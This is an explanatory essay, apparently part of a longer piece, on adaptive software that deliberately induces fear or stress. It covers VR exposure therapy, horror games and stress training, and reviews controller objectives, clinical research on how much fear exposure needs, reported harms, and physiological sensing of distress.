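# Limiting intensity when AI systems personalize fear and stress: exposure therapy, horror games and stress training

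## Software that frightens or stresses people on purpose

Some software frightens or stresses its users on purpose and changes what it shows them according to how they react. Therapists use it to treat phobias and trauma. Developers build it into horror games, and instructors use it to prepare soldiers, police officers and medical staff for work under pressure. In each case someone has to decide how much distress the software should cause and what will keep it from causing more.

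*Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) describes one such system, which the researchers built at the University of Alberta in Canada. A volunteer wears a virtual reality headset and keeps still while electrodes on the left palm measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating and which researchers use as a sign of arousal. The researchers first record a resting value for two minutes while the volunteer is shown a mountain landscape with birdsong. Then a small, grey, hairless spider appears far away. The software converts the skin conductance reading to a scale from 0 to 10 and tries to bring it to 3 for the first 140 seconds and to 7 for the next 140. Every 20 seconds it changes one feature of the spider, such as its size, its distance or the way it moves. With every feature at its highest setting, the spider is large, hairy and black, and jumps about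 close to the volunteer. The volunteers had no spider phobia, and the researchers set the two target levels, as a therapist would in treatment.

### The loop

A closed-loop system measures a person's reaction and uses it to choose what the person meets next. It has a target level of distress to produce. The controller, the part of the software that decides what to change, compares each sensor reading with that target. If the target is 7 and the reading is 4, the controller might bring a virtual spider closer. The wearer's palm sweats a little more in response, and 20 seconds later the controller has a new reading. If that reading is 8, the controller should move the spider back.

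Different fields have their own names for this feedback loop. Fairclough (2008), in *Fundamentals of physiological computing*, calls it the biocybernetic loop. Yannakakis and Melhart (2023), in *Affective Game Computing*, divide the version in games into four phases: the game elicits an emotion, senses signs of it, uses them to infer what the player feels, and adapts.

The system has to infer fear because no sensor measures it directly. Skin conductance is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for distress. A proxy can also change for other reasons. In Fairclough's example, blood pressure may rise when a person is excited, frustrated or stressed. The controller acts on the signal regardless of what caused the change.

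### What the distress is for

Exposure therapy is treatment in which a person repeatedly faces what they fear, in safe conditions, until the fear weakens. It is meant to counter avoidance, which may ease fear in the short term but can make it worse over the long term, as the American Psychological Association's *What is Exposure Therapy?* explains. For example, someone who is afraid of dogs may cross the road to avoid one, feel better at once, and never find out that the dog would have done nothing.

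Psychologists have four main accounts of why facing a fear helps, and Psychiatric Times' *Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders* treats them as compatible. For someone afraid of dogs, the reaction may fade with repetition (habituation), or the person may lose the learned link between dogs and bites (extinction). They may discover that they can cope (self-efficacy), or learn to interpret the dog and their own sweaty palms more realistically (emotional processing). In all four accounts, the patient has to face what they fear, which normally causes some fear. The accounts don't settle how much fear the treatment needs, which is an empirical question.

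Most therapists increase the exposure in steps. The therapist and patient list the objects and situations the patient fears and rank them by how much fear each would cause, which produces a fear hierarchy. They commonly use the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), on which people rate their distress from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst they have ever felt). A patient with a spider phobia might give 25 to a photograph, 60 to a live spider in a closed jar and 95 to a spider on the hand. Treatment begins low on the list. The patient keeps giving ratings during the exposure and typically moves up a step only after the rating for the current step has fallen a lot.

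Flooding uses the same hierarchy, but the patient starts with the most difficult and intense exposures, according to the Cleveland Clinic. A very frightening session is not necessarily a mistake, because a patient and a therapist can choose it knowingly.

Virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET) is exposure therapy delivered through a headset. It suits fears of situations that are hard to recreate. A patient who is afraid of flying can take a virtual flight in the psychologist's office, and a veteran can experience the sights and sounds of combat, which a therapist could not recreate safely in real life. VRET also makes the feared thing adjustable. A therapist has little control over how fast a live spider runs, but the speed, size, number and distance of virtual spiders are all settings that a controller can change.

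Players buy horror games to be frightened, and a game that leaves them calm has failed. Benford, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2012) defend the deliberate and systematic use of discomfort in cultural experiences generally, for entertainment, enlightenment and sociality, in *Uncomfortable Interactions*. Some games now also take readings from the player's body. *Nevermind*, a horror adventure from 2015, can monitor heart rate variability, skin conductance and facial expression, and it changes its images and sounds with the player's stress. A horror game can succeed as entertainment without making the player less afraid of anything afterwards. As entertainment, the fear only has to be worth having while it lasts, so the player is the main judge of how much is enough.

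Stress training uses distress to imitate the conditions of a job. Severe stress can impair a doctor's decisions, and this is why *Effects of Brief Mental Skills Training on Emergency Medicine Residents' Stress Response* makes a case for teaching mental skills to doctors who have to resuscitate patients with little time and little information. The best-known method is stress inoculation training, which teaches coping skills and then has people practise them under rising stress. Donald Meichenbaum, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, developed it in the late 1970s. It has three phases, which Trpkovici, Makai and colleagues (2025), in *The possible application of virtual reality for managing anxiety in athletes*, set out as follows:

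- Education. Trainees learn what stress does to people, how they themselves respond and which situations set them off.
- Coping skills. They learn deep breathing, muscle relaxation, ways to challenge negative thoughts and positive self-talk, and rehearse them in a controlled setting.
- Practice under stress. They use the skills in mildly stressful situations and then in harder ones.

Research that the police study *Stress-Activity Mapping* draws on suggests that people first acquire a skill best when stress is low, so the pressure comes after they have learned it. *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, which deals with military exercises that imitate capture by an enemy, describes stress "inoculation" as giving a person a stressor together with the means to handle it. Managing the stress successfully should protect the trainee later against the same stressor and similar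 ones. A trainee too overwhelmed to use any of the techniques goes through the stress without the experience that is meant to protect them.

*Discomfort* (schraefel and Jones, 2021) addresses designers of any software that builds a skill or habit. It argues that discomfort comes before adaptation, that adaptation leads to the new skill, and that designers have to deal with both preparation for the discomfort and recovery from it. Preparation and recovery are easy to leave out of a feedback loop that measures only the user's current level of arousal.

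Yannakakis and Melhart describe *StartleMart*, a game for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Its makers designed it for both exposure therapy and stress inoculation. The player walks round a supermarket picking up objects, and war sounds, stressful social scenes and flashbacks interrupt the shopping. The game adapts to the player's skin conductance. The right level of stress in a system like this has to be defined for each purpose, because the best level for weakening a fear may not be the best level for practising a breathing technique.

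### Who or what chooses the next stimulus

Plenty of frightening software has no closed loop. Some of it runs a fixed sequence, in which everyone meets the same things in the same order. In the trial protocol *Virtual reality exposure therapy with graded interviewer reactions for public speaking anxiety*, university students face a virtual interviewer whose reactions follow an order the researchers set beforehand. A fixed sequence can still be too much for a particular student, but a therapist can go through all of it in advance and see the worst it contains.

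In other systems, a therapist or operator watches the person and decides what comes next. Sensors can inform that decision. *Study protocol for a randomized clinical pilot trial investigating feasibility and efficacy* describes virtual reality sessions in which people who hear voices confront an avatar. Patient and therapist both receive live data on the patient's heart, to help find the right level of exposure. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues argue for automating the choice of spider because picking a suitable one for each patient by hand takes time, technical knowledge and insight into the patient.

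Automatic adaptation leaves the choice to the controller. Some controllers follow rules written by a designer. *A Predictive and Adaptive Virtual Exposure Framework for Spider Fear* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three progressive scenarios that switches to a relaxation mode when signs of bodily stress pass a preset threshold. *VRSPi* (Wriessnegger, Kiatthaveephong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses brain waves and heart rate to estimate, every 30 seconds, whether the wearer is closer to a relaxed or a fearful state. It then moves up, stays put or moves down on a scale of five levels, each with more and larger spiders than the last. The Alberta system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. During a session, it can learn that one wearer is bothered by spiders that jump and another by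 hairy ones, which a designer could not have specified beforehand.

Real systems often combine these. The Alberta researchers intend the therapist to set a target level of distress and the software to find the spider that produces it. The therapist would still decide how much distress to aim for, but would no longer know exactly what the patient was going to see.

### Holding a target and seeking a maximum

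Two controllers with the same sensor and the same library of spiders can treat the wearer very differently if their objectives differ. A controller that holds a target chooses spiders to minimize the gap between the measured distress, *m*, and the target, *t*. A controller that seeks the most distress possible chooses them to maximize *m*, without regard to *t*.

With a target of 7, a reading of 9 is as much of an error as a reading of 5, so at 9 the holding controller has to make the spider less frightening. The reward in the Alberta system is likewise highest at the target and lower on both sides of it. Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback, and Fairclough recommends it for systems meant to keep a user inside a safe or comfortable zone. Wriessnegger and colleagues similarly describe adaptive therapy as aiming to keep arousal within a therapeutic "window". For a maximum-seeking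 controller, 9 is better than 7, so its goal never requires it to reduce the intensity. It goes on until it runs out of frightening material or some limit outside the goal stops it. If it can also learn, it will get better at finding whatever frightens this particular person most.

An intermediate case is the positive feedback Fairclough describes, in which the loop might raise its own target as the person becomes more absorbed. This makes the loop unstable, though Fairclough thinks the momentum may suit learners and players, and suggests alternating it with periods of negative feedback so that they can consolidate. A rising target is not dangerous in itself. The Alberta target rises from 3 to 7, but the researchers fixed both numbers before the session. A fear hierarchy rises too, with each step waiting until the patient's fear has come down. When the loop raises its own target, the designer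 has to set an upper limit.

In their survey, Yannakakis and Melhart define adaptation in games as keeping the player's experience within predetermined bounds. Their best-known example, the 2008 zombie game *Left 4 Dead*, adjusts the number of zombies and the pacing to follow a tension curve. The curve is a target that changes over time, so even this horror game does not use a maximum-seeking controller.

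### Why too much distress is hard to recognise

Overshoot is distress above the level that serves the software's purpose or that the person agreed to. Any control system can overshoot, as when a heating system warms a room past the thermostat setting, but overshoot is hard to detect when the system is controlling a person's distress.

Most software that responds to emotion treats distress as a sign of failure. Fairclough's *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis* gives the typical case, in which the system detects frustration and tries to reduce it, for example by offering help or playing calming music. The earlier review includes a version of the video game *Pong* that became easier when the player's anxiety was high. The designer of such a system doesn't need to know precisely how much anxiety is too much, because any clear sign of it is a reason to ease off. If the sensor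 is wrong, the player gets an easier game than necessary.

A system that frightens people on purpose cannot use that rule, because it would remove the spider as soon as the spider began to frighten the patient. The therapist hopes to see sweating palms and a racing heart, but would also see them if the session had gone badly wrong. A reading of 7 against a target of 7 looks like success whether the patient is learning or sitting rigid and waiting for the session to end.

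Sensor errors also do more damage in software that frightens people on purpose. Fairclough's review calls it a "miss" when the system fails to detect a state the user feels. A miss in software built to help leaves the user without that help. In a fear loop, if a frightened person's skin conductance happens to stay low, the controller classifies them as calm and brings the spider closer.

Ordinary software may also need to allow some distress. Fairclough warns against systems that remove every bad feeling, since frustration can drive learning and anxiety can be a useful cue for someone operating dangerous equipment. Fairclough therefore recommends letting users feel a negative emotion for a while before the software reacts. Such software only tolerates distress, whereas a virtual spider causes it, so the spider's designer needs an upper limit from the start and some evidence besides arousal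 of how the person is doing.

That limit cannot be the same number for everyone, because the intensity a person agrees to can differ from the intensity that serves the purpose. A patient who has chosen flooding may rate the session at 90 on SUDS and still be within the limit, while someone who agreed to a mild first session may be past it at 50. A soldier may consent to almost any amount of stress and still gain nothing from stress that leaves them unable to use the coping skills. People also agree without knowing exactly what they will face. Someone can agree to see spiders, for example, without knowing which spider the software will find. Fairclough observes that users of a closed loop decide whether to start, but then give up some control to a system whose responses they cannot fully predict.

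## How much fear exposure therapy needs, and what harm it has done

A therapist using the Alberta system would have to set a target level of distress, and the obvious source for one is clinical research. The two theories that have shaped most of the research on this question differ on how frightened a patient should be and when an exposure should end.

### Emotional processing theory

Foa and Kozak (1986), in *Emotional Processing of Fear*, treat a fear as a structure in memory that works like a program for escaping danger. It contains information about the feared situation, the person's responses and what both mean. Two people may run in much the same way, one ahead of a competitor holding a baton and the other ahead of an attacker holding a club, but only the second is escaping a threat. In a phobia, the responses are excessive and the structure resists correction.

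On this account, treatment has to activate the fear, because patients can't revise a fear memory without retrieving it. It then has to supply information that contradicts the fear. A patient who is afraid of dogs gets some of that information from seeing that the dog doesn't bite, and some from their own body. Many patients believe that anxiety will last until they escape, or that it will drive them insane or stop their heart. When their pulse slows with the dog still in the room, they learn that anxiety passes by itself.

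Foa and Kozak name three signs that a patient is processing the fear: it rises when the exposure begins, falls before the exposure ends, and starts lower at the next session. Earlier studies had linked each sign with better results. For instance, phobic patients whose heart rate went up during the first frightening images gained more from treatment than patients who hardly reacted.

The theory therefore requires fear to rise and then fall during an exposure, but it doesn't specify how high the fear should rise. It gives more guidance on how long an exposure should last. In one study that Foa and Kozak review, volunteers anxious about public speaking imagined feared situations for 50 minutes in total. Those who did so without a break grew more anxious for about 25 minutes and then began to calm down. Those who had a 10-minute rest in the middle grew more anxious during each half without calming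 down, and they seemed to carry less improvement over to later sessions.

The time needed also depends on the fear. When facing what they feared, people with specific phobias began to calm down after about 20 minutes, while people with agoraphobia, who fear situations such as crowded shops and bus rides, took about an hour. A 30-minute session that is long enough for someone afraid of cats could therefore leave someone afraid of crowds close to peak fear.

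Fear can also be too strong. Foa and Kozak suggest that persistently high arousal stops patients from taking in the corrective information, but the studies available to them did not show where the limit lies. Some found the best results with high arousal, some with medium and some with low, and others found no connection. Rauch and Foa (2006), in *Emotional Processing Theory*, apply the theory to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and list both underengagement and overengagement as common difficulties in exposure.

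### Inhibitory learning

*Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) gives a different account of what the patient learns. It proposes that a patient who fears dogs forms a new link during exposure, between dogs and nothing happening, while the old link between dogs and bites remains. The two links compete whenever a dog appears. This would explain why fear so often comes back after successful treatment. It can return with time, in an unfamiliar place, or after an unrelated misfortune such as a car accident. The therapist's job is to make the new link strong and easy to recall.

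The further events depart from what the patient expected, the more the patient learns, so the therapist asks beforehand for a prediction that events can prove wrong. "I will get anxious" is useless because it will probably come true. One patient in the paper, a father with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), had unwanted images of suffocating his baby son. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that he would try to act on them if he rested his hand on the sleeping child's neck for ten minutes. The exposure was ten minutes long because anything shorter did not raise his expectation of harm. His instructions were to continue until the prediction had failed or he had reached the agreed goal, however distressed he felt.

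Under this model, an exposure can end with the patient as frightened as at the start. Craske and colleagues give the example of someone who fears that panicking in a lift will cause a heart attack, and who might take longer and longer rides even though the fear doesn't decline from one ride to the next. They also take items from the fear hierarchy in random order, though they usually start with the easiest so that patients don't refuse. They discuss how unlikely the feared harm was only after the exposure, because a patient who already believes a dog won't bite will be less surprised when it doesn't.

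| | Emotional processing | Inhibitory learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient has to learn | Harm is unlikely, and anxiety passes without escape | The expected harm does not follow |
| Fear during an exposure | Has to rise and then fall | May stay high, or go up and down |
| When to end an exposure | After fear has fallen | After the prediction has failed |
| What software would have to track | The course of distress over time | What the patient expects, and how strongly |

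Designers of virtual reality treatment have used both approaches. *Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Treating Social Anxiety* covers one study in which participants could go on to the next exercise when their anxiety had fallen by half, and two others with exercises built around participants' expectations. The difference matters a good deal for a closed loop. Electrodes on the palm can roughly measure the rise and fall that Foa and Kozak describe, but they cannot detect whether the patient expects the spider to jump at their face or has stopped expecting it, so the software has to ask the patient.

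### What the tests found

*Emotional Processing Theory Put to Test* (Rupp, Doebler and colleagues, 2016) pooled 21 studies that related the course of fear during exposure to treatment results. In the 17 studies with data on fear at the start (490 participants), initial fear had no linear relation to the outcome, so people who began more frightened did neither better nor worse on average. A drop in fear was associated with better results, both within sessions (five studies, 116 participants) and from one session to the next (eight studies, 304 participants).

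These results are less certain than they look. Rupp and colleagues found signs of selective reporting in the data on initial fear and on the fall in fear between sessions. A test for a straight-line relation can also miss a curved one, in which moderate fear works best and both extremes work badly. The link between falling fear and better outcomes doesn't establish that the fall causes the improvement, because a patient who is recovering for any reason will tend to be less afraid at each session. The link is also moderate. Simply Psychology's *Emotional Changes & Outcomes In Psychotherapy* gives a correlation of 0.38 between outcome and the fall in fear across sessions, from a 2024 meta-analysis by Sønderland and colleagues. That corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in outcome between patients.

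Individual studies disagree about whether patients improve more when their fear falls during a session. The review *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* includes two studies of young people with OCD. One found that patients whose fear fell more during exposures improved more, while the other found no link, either after treatment or three months later. Craske and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's fear at the end of exposure did not predict how afraid they were at follow-up. In *Inhibitory learning approaches to exposure therapy*, Jacoby and Abramowitz (2016) warn that treating a fall in fear as a sign of improvement could have unintended consequences.

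Fear can also fall during a session without any lasting benefit, and a controller that measured only arousal would classify such a session as a success. Foa and Kozak describe an experiment in which patients with OCD held an object they considered contaminated. On one day they played a video game while holding it, and on another they talked to the therapist about how it felt. Their anxiety and heart rate fell gradually both times. By the next day, their fear had returned if they had played the game but stayed low if they had talked about how it felt. Another patient, who felt contaminated by urine, reported intense anxiety that dropped sharply within three to five minutes, but this happened every day with no lasting improvement. The patient turned out to be imagining the contaminated spots frozen in place and then ignoring them.

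The evidence for expectations is mixed too. In *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, patients who went into remission and patients who did not had calmed down to a similar degree during their first exposure. But those who went into remission had expected to finish more distressed than they did, while the others had slightly underestimated their distress. In panic disorder, *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* found no link between outcome and changes in the gap between expected and felt fear, although a fall in expected fear did predict better results. Both studies measured how afraid patients expected to be, whereas the theory of Craske and colleagues concerns the harm a patient expects, such as fainting or being bitten.

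Craske and colleagues cite one comparison about when to stop. One group of people with a fear of bodily sensations practised bringing those sensations on until they put the chance of the feared outcome below 5 per cent. They did better than people who did the standard version of the exercise.

### Raising fear on purpose

In January 2026, Richter, Hamm and colleagues published a direct test of whether more fear helps, *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment*. They randomly assigned 124 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia at five German clinics to one of two versions of a 12-session treatment. In sessions 7 to 11, all the patients went into situations they feared, starting with a bus ride, and stayed until the fear subsided.

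Patients in one group also worked to keep their fear up, in effect acting as their own controller. They brought on unpleasant bodily sensations, for example by breathing too fast, or spelled out the disaster they expected. They repeated this whenever their fear dropped by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave up only when two repeats failed to raise it.

The instructions did raise fear, though only in the exposures that therapists had tailored to each patient. Initial fear there averaged 4.2 in the group that raised it and 2.7 in the other group. At the end of treatment, the patients who had raised their fear had improved less on two of the four main measures:

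- Clinicians' ratings of overall severity, on a scale from 1 to 7, had fallen by 1.2 points, against 1.9 in the comparison group.
- Scores on a questionnaire about panic and agoraphobia had fallen by 10.7 points, against 15.1.

The groups did not differ clearly on the other two measures. Four months later they were similar on all four, because the group with more fear had caught up. In the combined sample, patients' fear during the first bus ride and the tailored exposures was unrelated to how much they improved.

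An earlier, smaller trial, which Richter and colleagues recount, had suggested otherwise. In 1997 Craske and colleagues found that patients with the same diagnosis did better when they combined real-life exposure with exercises that provoked bodily sensations than with breathing retraining. Since breathing retraining is meant to calm people, the result may reflect the drawbacks of soothing patients as much as the benefits of frightening them. The German trial compared moderate fear with slightly higher fear, so it doesn't show what happens at 8 or 9 out of 10. It also didn't test what happens when an exposure ends at peak fear, since both groups were supposed to stay until their fear had subsided.

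### Graded, variable and flooding formats

*Is the hierarchy necessary?* (Jacoby, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2019) compared exposure that moved gradually up the fear hierarchy with exposure that varied in intensity. Each of the 40 participants had an unwanted obsessional thought that they found moderately distressing. All had four sessions, 19 with gradual exposure and 21 with variable exposure. The two groups improved by similar amounts. Three months later, the variable group had improved further, while the gradual group had only kept its gains. This difference was moderate in size but not statistically significant.

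More surprisingly, five people withdrew from the gradual group and none from the variable group, although therapists usually defend increasing difficulty gradually as easier to bear. The sample was small and not clinical, however, and someone seeking help for a severe disorder might react differently to facing a hard item early.

The trials that Craske and colleagues review give somewhat more support for variability. Varying the stimuli helped prevent fear from returning in people afraid of spiders and in people afraid of heights, but there was only a trend toward this benefit in people afraid of contamination. Variable exposure usually caused more anxiety during the sessions. Craske and colleagues also report that people whose fear went up and down more during exposure had better outcomes, but Jacoby and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

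Keane, Fairbank and colleagues (1989), in *Implosive (flooding) therapy reduces symptoms of PTSD in Vietnam combat veterans*, assigned 24 veterans either to 14 to 16 sessions of flooding or to a waiting list, and found that flooding reduced symptoms more than waiting did. The study did not test whether a gentler start would have worked just as well.

The best session length is also unclear. The studies in Foa and Kozak's review favoured long exposures. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Chang, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 randomised trials of VRET with 1,649 participants and found larger effects on anxiety and phobia when sessions lasted under an hour. But the trials also differed in their comparison groups. Several with long sessions compared virtual exposure with real exposure, while some with short sessions compared it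 with a waiting list or usual care, which are weaker comparisons and make a treatment's effect look larger regardless of session length.

### Why a fixed level makes a poor target

None of this research identifies a level of anxiety that a controller should maintain. The pooled studies showed no linear relation between initial fear and outcome, and deliberately keeping fear elevated slowed improvement in the one trial here that tried it.

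Holding fear at a set level also conflicts with the purpose of exposure. Suppose a patient is getting used to a spider on the far side of the room. The reading drops below the target, and the controller responds with a bigger or closer spider. According to emotional processing theory, the patient needed to feel the fear subside with the original spider still there, and the controller prevented this. Inhibitory learning does not require fear to subside, but a patient could spend the whole session at 7 without testing the belief that the spider will jump at their face. The Alberta system's 140 seconds at each target would also be too short for phobic patients, since the people with specific phobias in Foa and Kozak's review needed about 20 minutes to start calming down.

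A level of distress is more useful as a boundary than as a target. Both theories need the patient to notice and engage with the feared thing, so if measured distress never rises above its resting level, there is reason to check whether the patient is engaging. An upper limit protects patients from distress they did not agree to, even though nobody yet knows at what point distress stops them learning. Between those boundaries, the goal should be a change in the patient, such as a lower estimate of the chance of being bitten, and measured distress can rise and fall. Starting low can still be sensible because it makes people more willing to begin.

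### Patients who got worse

The idea of an upper limit rests partly on reports of patients whom exposure seemed to harm. *Psychiatric complications during flooding therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Pitman and colleagues, 1991) describes six such cases. Complications included worsening depression, a relapse into alcoholism and the onset of panic disorder. In most of the cases, flooding appeared to have stirred up shame, guilt, anger and the patient's harsh judgements about the trauma. Pitman and colleagues suggest that flooding may not relieve those emotions the way it relieves anxiety.

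A controller could not tell from skin conductance that such a patient was ashamed or angry rather than afraid. We need trials to learn how common this problem is, because six hand-picked cases cannot show that.

In an early trial by Tarrier and colleagues, 31 per cent of patients got worse with imaginal exposure, in which they relive the trauma in their minds, compared with 9.1 per cent with cognitive therapy, which works on how patients think about the trauma. *Primum Non Nocere (First Do No Harm)*, by Jayawickreme, Cahill and colleagues (2013), explains why this difference is hard to interpret. The trial counted patients as worse if their score rose by even one point on a PTSD interview scored from 0 to 136, and a one-point change is well within the interview's measurement error. Other measures in the trial did not show the difference, and six months later it had gone. The trial also had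 no untreated group, so nobody knows how many patients would have got worse without treatment.

Jayawickreme and colleagues tried to do better by pooling four trials with 361 women who had PTSD after an assault. The treatments were prolonged exposure, which combines imaginal exposure with visits to safe but avoided places, and other therapies that include some exposure. They counted a woman as worse only if her score had risen by more than the standard error of the difference between two measurements:

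SED = √(2 × SEM²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

Here SD is the spread of scores in a reference group, and *r* is how closely two measurements of the same person agree. One of the two PTSD interviews has an SD of 11.1 and an *r* of 0.77, so its threshold is 7.53 points on a scale from 0 to 51.

| | Treatment | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD reliably worse | 0 of 262 (0%) | 8 of 99 (8.1%) |
| Depression reliably worse | 5 of 255 (2.0%) | 10 of 84 (11.9%) |
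| PTSD reliably better | 240 of 262 (91.6%) | 36 of 99 (36.4%) |
| Left before the end (prolonged exposure alone) | 47 of 182 (26%) | 12 of 112 (11%) |

The first three rows count only women who completed the study. Among them, treatment looks much safer than waiting. The zero for the 135 women who had prolonged exposure alone is uncertain. By a common rule of thumb, when an event does not occur in *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 2.2 per cent.

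The bottom row matters more for judging overshoot, because a woman pushed too far by the therapy might well have left. Jayawickreme and colleagues looked into this in the trial with the highest dropout. Of 57 women who left, 49 had filled in a questionnaire before treatment and at least once later. Of these, 6 per cent had become reliably worse, close to the 5 per cent on the waiting list, and 59 per cent had become reliably better. This is only partly reassuring, because the women filled in the questionnaire just at even-numbered sessions, so someone who left after a terrible fifth session would have given her last answers at the fourth.

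It is also unclear whether frightening sessions caused these women to drop out. In one of the trials, 27 per cent dropped out of prolonged exposure, and the same share dropped out of a mainly cognitive therapy that involved only written accounts of the trauma. Adding coping skills to prolonged exposure did not keep more women in treatment. In the trial that tested this, 8 of 30 women left the combined programme, compared with 2 of the 25 who received only prolonged exposure. Among the German patients with panic disorder, 28 per cent dropped out overall, and those who had to raise their fear were not significantly more likely to leave.

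Three of the paper's authors had run the four trials, including Edna Foa, who helped develop both emotional processing theory and prolonged exposure. The trials also excluded people with psychosis, severe suicidal intent, or dependence on alcohol or drugs. This was sensible, but it means the low rates apply to screened patients with a trained therapist in the room. Software sold directly to the public would have no screening or therapist unless its makers provided them.

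### Harm in virtual reality trials

There is less evidence on harm from VRET. Goldsmith, Zerzan and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for the US Department of Veterans Affairs in *Virtual reality for treating mental health disorders and prevention of suicide*. They examined 45 studies of the disorders they prioritized, most with fewer than 100 participants, and judged the evidence on adverse effects "very uncertain" for all of those disorders. The review therefore doesn't support calling virtual exposure either dangerous or harmless.

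We know much more about its benefits. Chang and colleagues found a large average effect on phobia symptoms and moderate effects on anxiety and PTSD. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* (Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar, 2026), a review of 41 randomised trials, concludes that virtual exposure generally works as well as real exposure for specific phobias, social anxiety and panic disorder with agoraphobia. For PTSD, Goldsmith and colleagues found that prolonged exposure in virtual reality may produce less improvement than ordinary prolonged exposure immediately after treatment, with little or no difference three months later.

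Trials of treatment without a therapist come closest to what an automated system would do. Chang and colleagues include a British trial by Freeman and colleagues (2018), in which 49 people with a fear of heights had six half-hour automated sessions over about two weeks and 51 had usual care. They also include a Swedish trial by Miloff and colleagues (2019), in which 50 people with a spider phobia had one three-hour automated session and 50 faced real spiders with a therapist. According to Ghorayeb and colleagues, the automated treatment in the Swedish trial was not inferior to the therapist's. But a trial with 50 people in a group will usually miss rare harm. If an automated session seriously set back one patient in 100, a group of 50 would contain no such patient about 60 per cent of the time.

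In *Responsible Trauma Research* (Degenhard, Rukzio and colleagues, 2026), two therapists and a software developer built individual virtual scenes for 11 hospital patients with complex PTSD, which follows prolonged or repeated trauma such as childhood abuse. These patients have many highly personal triggers, so an incidental detail in a scene can set off an unintended flashback. This happened in the study, among other problems. Some patients also made progress they had been unable to make for years, and simple objects could be as effective as elaborate scenes. The study had no control group and at most five sessions per patient, so it cannot provide a rate of harm.

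It does show a weakness in ordering a stimulus library from mild to severe, because a patient with complex PTSD may find an ordinary object in the background worse than anything the designer marked as intense. The software developer, who had no experience of trauma therapy, also found the sessions emotionally stressful, a kind of harm that trials of patients would not record.

Even good average rates would not give a controller's designer enough information. A trial that measures symptoms only before and after treatment can show that few patients got worse, but not which patients spent ten minutes at an intensity they had not agreed to, or whether the same software setting helped one patient and set back another. To find out, researchers would have to record what each patient saw, how they reacted and how they were in the days afterwards, and ask every patient about harm, including those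 who stopped coming.

### Too little fear

Avoiding exposure therapy for fear of doing harm can also leave patients worse off. Jayawickreme and colleagues note that many clinicians do not use exposure for PTSD, often because they lack training or worry that patients will get worse. In their data, about a third of the women on the waiting list improved reliably and 8 per cent got worse, while more than nine in ten of those who completed treatment improved. Cautious therapists may offer another effective treatment, so their patients may fare better than women on a waiting list, but leaving PTSD untreated is clearly risky.

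A therapist who uses exposure can also keep it too mild, for example by stopping too soon. In a study that Foa and Kozak review, people with agoraphobia went into feared situations either for two hours straight or for four half-hour segments with breaks. Heart rates in the two-hour group hardly fell until after the first hour, so patients who took a break every 30 minutes probably stopped each time before their bodies calmed down. In another study they review, a single 80-minute exposure worked better for OCD than eight 10-minute exposures. A controller that ends the scene whenever the wearer looks distressed could cut exposures short in the same way.

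Another way is to let patients keep safety signals, such as a companion, a phone or a pill in the pocket, which allow them to believe they escaped harm only because help was near. Craske and colleagues advise therapists to phase these out, but the evidence is mixed. Some experiments found that safety signals weakened treatment, while others found no such effect, including one in which people afraid of contamination could use hygienic wipes after each exposure.

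Exposure that is too weak is also harder to notice than exposure that is too strong. Overwhelmed patients may cry, take off the headset or not come back, while patients who were never afraid sit quietly, as do patients who have got over their fear. Foa and Kozak point out that nobody can tell these two quiet groups apart from only a few measurements, and they recommend measuring repeatedly to see whether fear rose before it fell.

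Therapists also can't tell from a disappointing result which mistake they made. According to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, about 30 per cent of patients still report clinical-level symptoms after exposure therapy for PTSD. Some may have needed longer or harder exposures, and some may have had too much. Others may have needed help with shame or guilt, which changing the software's settings would not have provided.

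## How distress is measured, and how the measurement goes wrong

A limit on distress is only as good as the software's estimate of that distress. The estimate can come from body sensors, the person's behavior, or the person's own numerical rating. Most adaptive systems rely on sensors, which give a continuous reading without interrupting the person.

### What each signal records

Skin conductance has a slow component and a fast one. The skin conductance level drifts over tens of seconds with general arousal. Skin conductance responses are brief rises that start a few seconds after an event, such as a spider jumping. The Alberta controller built by Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues follows the level. After a pilot with three people, they chose a 20-second interval as a compromise between giving the level time to change and keeping the volunteers from getting bored. Part of any reading may still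 be a reaction to the previous spider. Because sweat also cools the body, a hot room or a long time in a headset can raise the level without any change in fear.

Heart rate changes within a few beats, but it also changes when someone stands up, speaks or takes a deep breath. Many systems add heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which takes longer to measure. Ten seconds contain only about 10 to 15 heartbeats, too few for a reliable measurement, according to *Baseline normalization choices inflate classification performance in wearable health monitoring* (Tognotti, Otesteanu and colleagues, 2026). The models in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (Uendes, Antonides and colleagues, 2026) used 30-second segments, the shortest that earlier work had found reliable, and did better with 60-second ones. A controller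 that acts every 20 seconds would have to act before it had a reliable measurement.

Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain waves within milliseconds. The spider software of Wriessnegger and colleagues uses frontal alpha asymmetry (FAA), which compares the strength of alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles per second) on the two sides of the front of the head:

FAA = ln(alpha power on the right) − ln(alpha power on the left)

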